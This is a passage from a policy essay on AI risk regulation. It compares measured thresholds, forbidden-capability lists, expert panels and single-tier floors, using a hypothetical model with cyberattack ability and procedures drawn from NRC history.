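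Researchers have written a good deal since 2025 about where AI risk thresholds should lie, but much less about who should apply the label and who could challenge a refusal to apply it. The main evidence on those questions is the NRC's record, and applying its lessons to AI requires inference.

### Who decides how much risk is acceptable?

The research builds on a distinction that Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) drew in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*. A risk threshold limits the chance of a harm, for example by capping how much a model may raise the likelihood of a costly cyberattack. A capability threshold limits what a model can do. They considered risk thresholds more principled, but developers have mostly adopted capability thresholds.

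*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) contrasts this with older industries. American aviation guidance says that failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing should happen no more than once in a billion flight-hours. Britain's nuclear regulator treats a yearly risk of death above 1 in 10,000 as unacceptable and one below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. An AI capability threshold is not based on any such figure and shows only that a harm is possible, not how likely it is.

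According to *Bounding the Black Box* (2026), no major jurisdiction has set an acceptable failure rate for high-risk AI, and neither engineers nor companies certifying themselves should choose it. In the meantime, companies describe acceptable risk in words rather than numbers. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticizes one developer's promise to bring risk to an "appropriate" or "acceptable" level as "vague and discretionary". UCS made a similar criticism of "adequate" in 1988.

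In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear field and found those on domestic safety rules fairly optimistic. Several writers treat the NRC as a possible blueprint, but they may not all have in mind a floor that ignores cost. The Centre for Future Generations' *Establishing AI risk thresholds* finds that government agencies in the nuclear, aviation, food and drug industries commonly define acceptable risk by weighing a technology's advantages against its dangers. American law forbids the NRC to do that when it sets the floor. A legislature that copied the practice of other dangerous industries could therefore end up with a standard that already takes cost into account.

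### A model already on sale

To see how the designs differ, suppose a company earns $100 million a month from an AI model. Five months after the launch, a government laboratory finds that the model can break into a simulated corporate network without human help. The company could reserve the model's full abilities for vetted customers and block hacking requests from everyone else. It expects that this would cost $40 million a month in lost sales, or $240 million over the six more months it had planned to sell the model.

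Suppose also that the law requires developers to keep their models adequately safe whatever the cost. The company says the model is already safe enough, but outside security researchers disagree.

| Design | Who applies the label | Dispute it removes | Dispute it creates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured threshold | A testing laboratory | Whether officials shaded the finding | Whether the test is a good one |
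| Forbidden list | A regulator or court | How much risk is too much | Whether the model fits the wording |
| Expert judgment with published reasons | A panel of experts | Whether a rigid line suits the case | Whether cost swayed the experts |
| Single tier | Whoever enforces the floor | Which tier a measure belongs to | How high the only tier should be |

### A measured threshold

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) proposes a design of this kind, with a minimum that all developers would share and any developer could exceed. For cyberattacks, a developer would have to add safeguards once its model completed a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network. Testers would fix the number of attempts in advance and give the model a budget of 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes.

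They prefer a yes-or-no trigger because then nobody has to defend a particular success rate, such as 5 percent. No model released before 2026 had completed the attack. In April 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.5, which completed it in 2 of 10 attempts, and Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview, which completed it in 6 of 10. OpenAI added safeguards under its own published threshold. Anthropic had no cyber threshold but chose to limit its model to selected organizations. A shared floor would have required both companies to act.

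The yes-or-no trigger still has a number hidden in it, because the result depends on how many attempts the testers allow. If a model succeeds 5 percent of the time, its chance of failing every attempt, and so passing the test, is:

10 attempts: 0.95^10 = 0.60, or 60 percent

50 attempts: 0.95^50 = 0.08, or 8 percent

A company would therefore ask for ten attempts and its critics for fifty. Anterola and colleagues try to prevent one lucky success from deciding the outcome by requiring the lower end of a confidence interval to be above zero. But this safeguard has no effect, because with the statistical method they name, a single success always puts the lower end above zero. Models also succeed more often with larger token budgets, and the researchers who ran the tests saw no sign of this leveling off.

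In the invented case, the laboratory would apply the label because the model had succeeded in, say, one of ten attempts. No official could call the model safe to spare the company $240 million. But the company would argue that a simulated network is easier to attack than a real one, or that the laboratory tested the model without the filters that ordinary customers face. Anterola and colleagues accept that the test does not directly measure success in real crime. If the model had failed all ten attempts, the security researchers would dispute the test instead.

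A threshold for the probability of harm would be closer to a true risk limit, but it would leave more to argue about. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) points out that a harm can look rare or common depending on how people define the event. Suppose each conversation with a model has a one-in-a-billion chance of leading to a serious attack, and customers have a billion conversations a year. If the conversations are independent, the chance of at least one attack is:

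1 − (1 − 0.000000001)^1,000,000,000 = 0.63, or 63 percent

The company would quote the risk per conversation, while its critics would quote the risk per year. They could also disagree over which end of the estimate's uncertainty range to use.

Some dangers may not yet be measurable. Anterola and colleagues could not propose a working threshold for biological weapons, because sophisticated attacks are so rare that nobody can check experts' estimates against real events. Every existing test is too easy for current models, not widely validated, or too narrow to cover an attack from planning to release. A legislature that relied only on measured thresholds would have to leave out biological weapons, one of the gravest risks.

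### A list of forbidden capabilities or uses

A legislature could instead ban abilities or uses by name. Once a regulator found that a model had a listed ability, nobody would need to estimate the likelihood of harm or defend an acceptable number of deaths.

People would first have to agree on the list. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) describes two recent attempts. Participants at the Athens Roundtable, a conference, named seven areas that needed "red lines". The Global Call for AI Red Lines, a campaign, reported agreement on six areas, which did not include AI control of critical infrastructure or threats to human rights.

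Both lists include offensive hacking, so a ban based on either might cover the model in the invented case, but the regulator would still have to interpret the wording. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) finds that a phrase like "meaningful uplift" (significant help in making a biological weapon) identifies the right concern but is too loose to enforce consistently. AI researchers interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) had similar doubts about banning AI that improves itself, since a loose definition might cover ordinary software optimization. They were divided on red lines in general. One called them "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy", while another feared that drawing them too early would hold back useful work.

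Suppose the law bans models that are "able to carry out cyberattacks autonomously". The company would say that one success in a simulation does not amount to an ability, and that its customers use the same skill to find weaknesses in their own networks. Its more serious problem would be that its fix blocks access to the ability without removing it. Developers can try to make a model "unlearn" a skill, but Ziosi and colleagues report that determined users can often restore the skill.

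If the ban covers whatever the model can do, the $240 million fix does not satisfy it, and the company must withdraw the model and lose $600 million. If the ban covers only what ordinary customers can get the model to do, the two sides will argue about how good the filters are, much as they would over Europe's "reasonable safety measures". A ban on uses would be easier to write, but it would mainly apply to criminals who misuse the model, since the developer could say that it had not attacked anyone.

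An expensive result would also put pressure on the legislature to change the list. Congress rescued saccharin that way.

### Expert judgment with published reasons

Under this design, a panel would decide whether the model was adequately safe in all the circumstances and publish its reasons either way. This would resemble the NRC's approach, except that the NRC need not explain a finding that a measure is unnecessary. The panel could consider evidence that a single test leaves out, such as whether criminals have already used the model and how often users get past its filters.

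The company would probably submit a "safety case", a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the model is safe to sell in a given setting. Several industries use them. Ziosi and colleagues warn that a safety case cannot rule out dangers nobody has thought of, and so may create a false sense of safety when the technology is poorly understood.

Cost can also return through this kind of reasoning. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), which compares AI safety cases with those in older industries, notes that whoever is responsible for a risk may decide to deploy a system if reducing the risk further would be "grossly disproportionate" to the improvement. It also describes the opposite problem, that the severity of human extinction appears infinite, so even a negligible chance of it seems intolerable. An expert who took this literally would ban almost every advanced model, while an expert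 who did not would have to decide which remote dangers to disregard and might well choose the ones that were expensive to prevent.

In the invented case, the hardest argument before the panel would be about the model's benefits. Anterola and colleagues estimate, with inputs they chose for illustration, that public access to a model as capable as Mythos Preview would add $67.9 billion a year to the harm from cybercrime. That figure leaves out the help the model would give network defenders. Allowing for such help against phishing and other common crimes lowered the estimate to as little as $30.7 billion.

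The company could fairly ask the panel to count attacks the model prevents, because those are a matter of safety. For the same reason, Justice Breyer thought EPA could weigh one health risk against another. The panel could not count the company's lost sales. Published reasons would let critics check which benefits the panel relied on, but not what its members privately thought about the $240 million.

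### A single tier

A legislature could also set a floor, whether a test, a list or an expert judgment, and give the regulator no power to require anything beyond it. Neither charge against the NRC could then be made in its usual form. Officials could not use the label to escape a cost test, because there would be none, and they could not call a necessary measure optional and then reject it as too expensive.

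People would instead argue about how strict the floor should be. Developers would want a lenient one because they would have to meet all of it regardless of cost, while safety advocates would want a strict one because they could get nothing beyond it. Officials might also hesitate to apply the floor, as EPA apparently did with hazardous air pollutants when it feared that the law required zero emissions.

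Suppose the laboratory in the invented case had recorded only one success in 50 attempts, and the regulator doubted that this made the model unsafe. With two tiers, the regulator could still order a $100,000 improvement in monitoring because the benefit justified the cost, whereas with one tier it would have to impose the $240 million fix or do nothing. The two British nuclear figures that Ziosi and colleagues cite are far apart, and under the usual approach operators must reduce risks that fall between such figures as far as is reasonably practicable. Safety regulators seem to find a middle zone useful even though they then have to enforce its boundaries.

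The opposite kind of single tier would let cost count everywhere. On the illustrative estimate of $67.9 billion a year, the fix would pass easily:

$67.9 billion × 0.5 years = about $34 billion of harm, against a cost of $0.24 billion

But the model in that estimate was more capable than the invented one, and the estimate assumes that the fix would prevent all of the harm. It also depends on the annual cost of cybercrime worldwide, which could be anywhere from $100 billion to $1 trillion, and on assumptions about how much AI would increase the number of attacks and their chance of success. A developer's experts could produce a far smaller number, and nobody could prove them wrong. Ziosi and colleagues consider cost-benefit analysis poorly suited to decisions with such high stakes and so much uncertainty. This is probably the best argument for an AI floor that ignores cost, because it protects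 the public when a safeguard has a real benefit but nobody can put a dollar value on it.

### Which way the differences from reactors cut

AI has no long record of accident frequencies. This lack of data helps the developer if a regulator has to show that a model is dangerous, but it keeps the model off the market if the developer has to show that the model is safe. Hatz describes a proposal of the second kind, "affirmative safety", under which developers would have to demonstrate that certain risks stay below set thresholds. Nuclear plant operators already bear this kind of burden when they first apply for a license, but the backfit rule largely shifts it to the NRC.

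*The Stories We Govern By* (2025) notes that the NRC updated its rules after Three Mile Island and Fukushima, whereas people often portray an AI catastrophe as final. Regulators who expected no second chance would have good reason to set the AI floor high, but they would have less evidence to defend it when a developer called it arbitrary. Some risks have more data than others, though, and cybercrime is common enough to study.

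AI improves so quickly that any line will go out of date. On the hacking test, Anthropic's February 2026 model failed all ten attempts, and its April model succeeded six times. A regulator that reviewed the line once a year would have missed the change. Frequent revision gives both sides more chances to lobby, but each decision matters less because companies soon replace the model it concerns.

Rapid progress can also weaken a standard. The company in the invented case might argue that rivals already sell equally capable models, so its own adds little danger. Ziosi and colleagues warn that if developers keep comparing new models with the latest ones, the total risk can rise without anyone noticing. Anterola and colleagues face the same problem in setting a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. A company would cross it if its models improved at five times the normal rate for three months.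 They insist on measuring the normal rate over a fixed past period, because a company that accelerated steadily might never cross the threshold if the baseline kept moving. They calculate that Mythos Preview represented progress at about 2.7 times the earlier rate, so it did not cross the threshold.

Finally, few AI developers hold licenses or have relied on an official's approval, which favors a strict floor. Exelon could say that the NRC had twice accepted its valves, but the company in the invented case has no such approval. Its customers may have built products on the model, however, and would object to losing it. Reliance on official approval will also grow once governments begin approving models. The rules on changing an approved model's requirements would be easier to write before any company has an approval to defend.

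### Which procedures would help?

Researchers have discussed independent testing of AI at length. The argument for the other procedures is based mainly on what happened at the NRC and EPA.

The NRC already has a duty to act once it makes the finding, but Davis-Besse showed that officials who do not want the remedy can avoid making the finding. An AI law could instead tie the duty to an event that officials do not control. If a model failed a recognized test, the regulator would have 30 days either to apply the label or to explain in writing why the model was adequately safe. In the invented case, the 30 days would begin with the laboratory's report.

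The fix would also have to take effect while any appeal continued. Exelon spent about 11 months appealing the Byron and Braidwood backfit. The AI company plans to replace its model within six months, so it could avoid the fix by prolonging its appeal until then. But enforcing the order early would cost the company $40 million a month, which would be unfair if it later won, so the law should also set a short deadline for deciding the appeal.

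A written evaluation would be more useful if officials had to produce one whichever way they decided. It should state the evidence, the objections officials rejected and any benefits they counted. Some of it would have to stay secret, because a detailed account of how a model breaks into networks would help criminals. A reviewer with clearance could read the full version, and the public could read a summary of the reasoning.

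A separate body could make it harder for one person to both negotiate with a company and decide whether its product is safe. At Davis-Besse, the same NRC director prepared the shutdown order and accepted the owner's alternative. An AI law could have one body make the safety finding and another choose among adequate fixes, where it may properly consider cost. OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki wants auditors, government agencies or international bodies to enforce required safety standards, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*.

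Independence is hard to secure. Ziosi and colleagues cite research on early AI audits in which the developer chose and paid the auditor, set the scope and could sometimes block publication. Proposed remedies include pooled funding, a regulator's list of auditors who rotate between companies, and a legal right to publish critical findings. Auditors would also need deep access, because tests of a model's answers alone tend to miss problems. Few organizations have the necessary skills and computing equipment. A body that did not bear the consequences of its findings might also apply the label too readily, so developers would need a right of appeal.

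Letting courts review the regulator's refusals to apply the label would fill the largest gap in the NRC's system. A security researcher who had reproduced the laboratory's result could petition the regulator to apply the label and, if it refused, go to court. The law would have to grant this right expressly, because American courts otherwise presume they cannot review an agency's decision not to enforce. Requiring a reproducible result would keep out most frivolous petitions, but also some serious ones, particularly about biological weapons, where no good test exists. For those, the regulator could accept a petition supported by several qualified experts.

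Scheduled revisions would keep the floor current, but they should treat changes to the test separately from changes to the level of protection. If models have outgrown an old test, a harder one may preserve the same protection. If regulators decide that the public should accept more risk, they are redefining the floor and should say so. Without this separation, a developer could present a weaker standard as a technical update. Updating risk estimates continuously would not remove the need to decide how much risk is acceptable. *CENTRY* (2026) proposes a system that does this, but someone must still specify which harms count and the "risk budgets" a model must stay within.

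Regulators could instead tie revisions to progress in monitoring AI, as OpenAI's proposal does, but developers would then have a reason to exaggerate that progress. A fixed date avoids that problem, provided the law specifies what happens if the regulator misses it. The old floor should then stay in force, because letting it lapse would reward whoever delayed the review.
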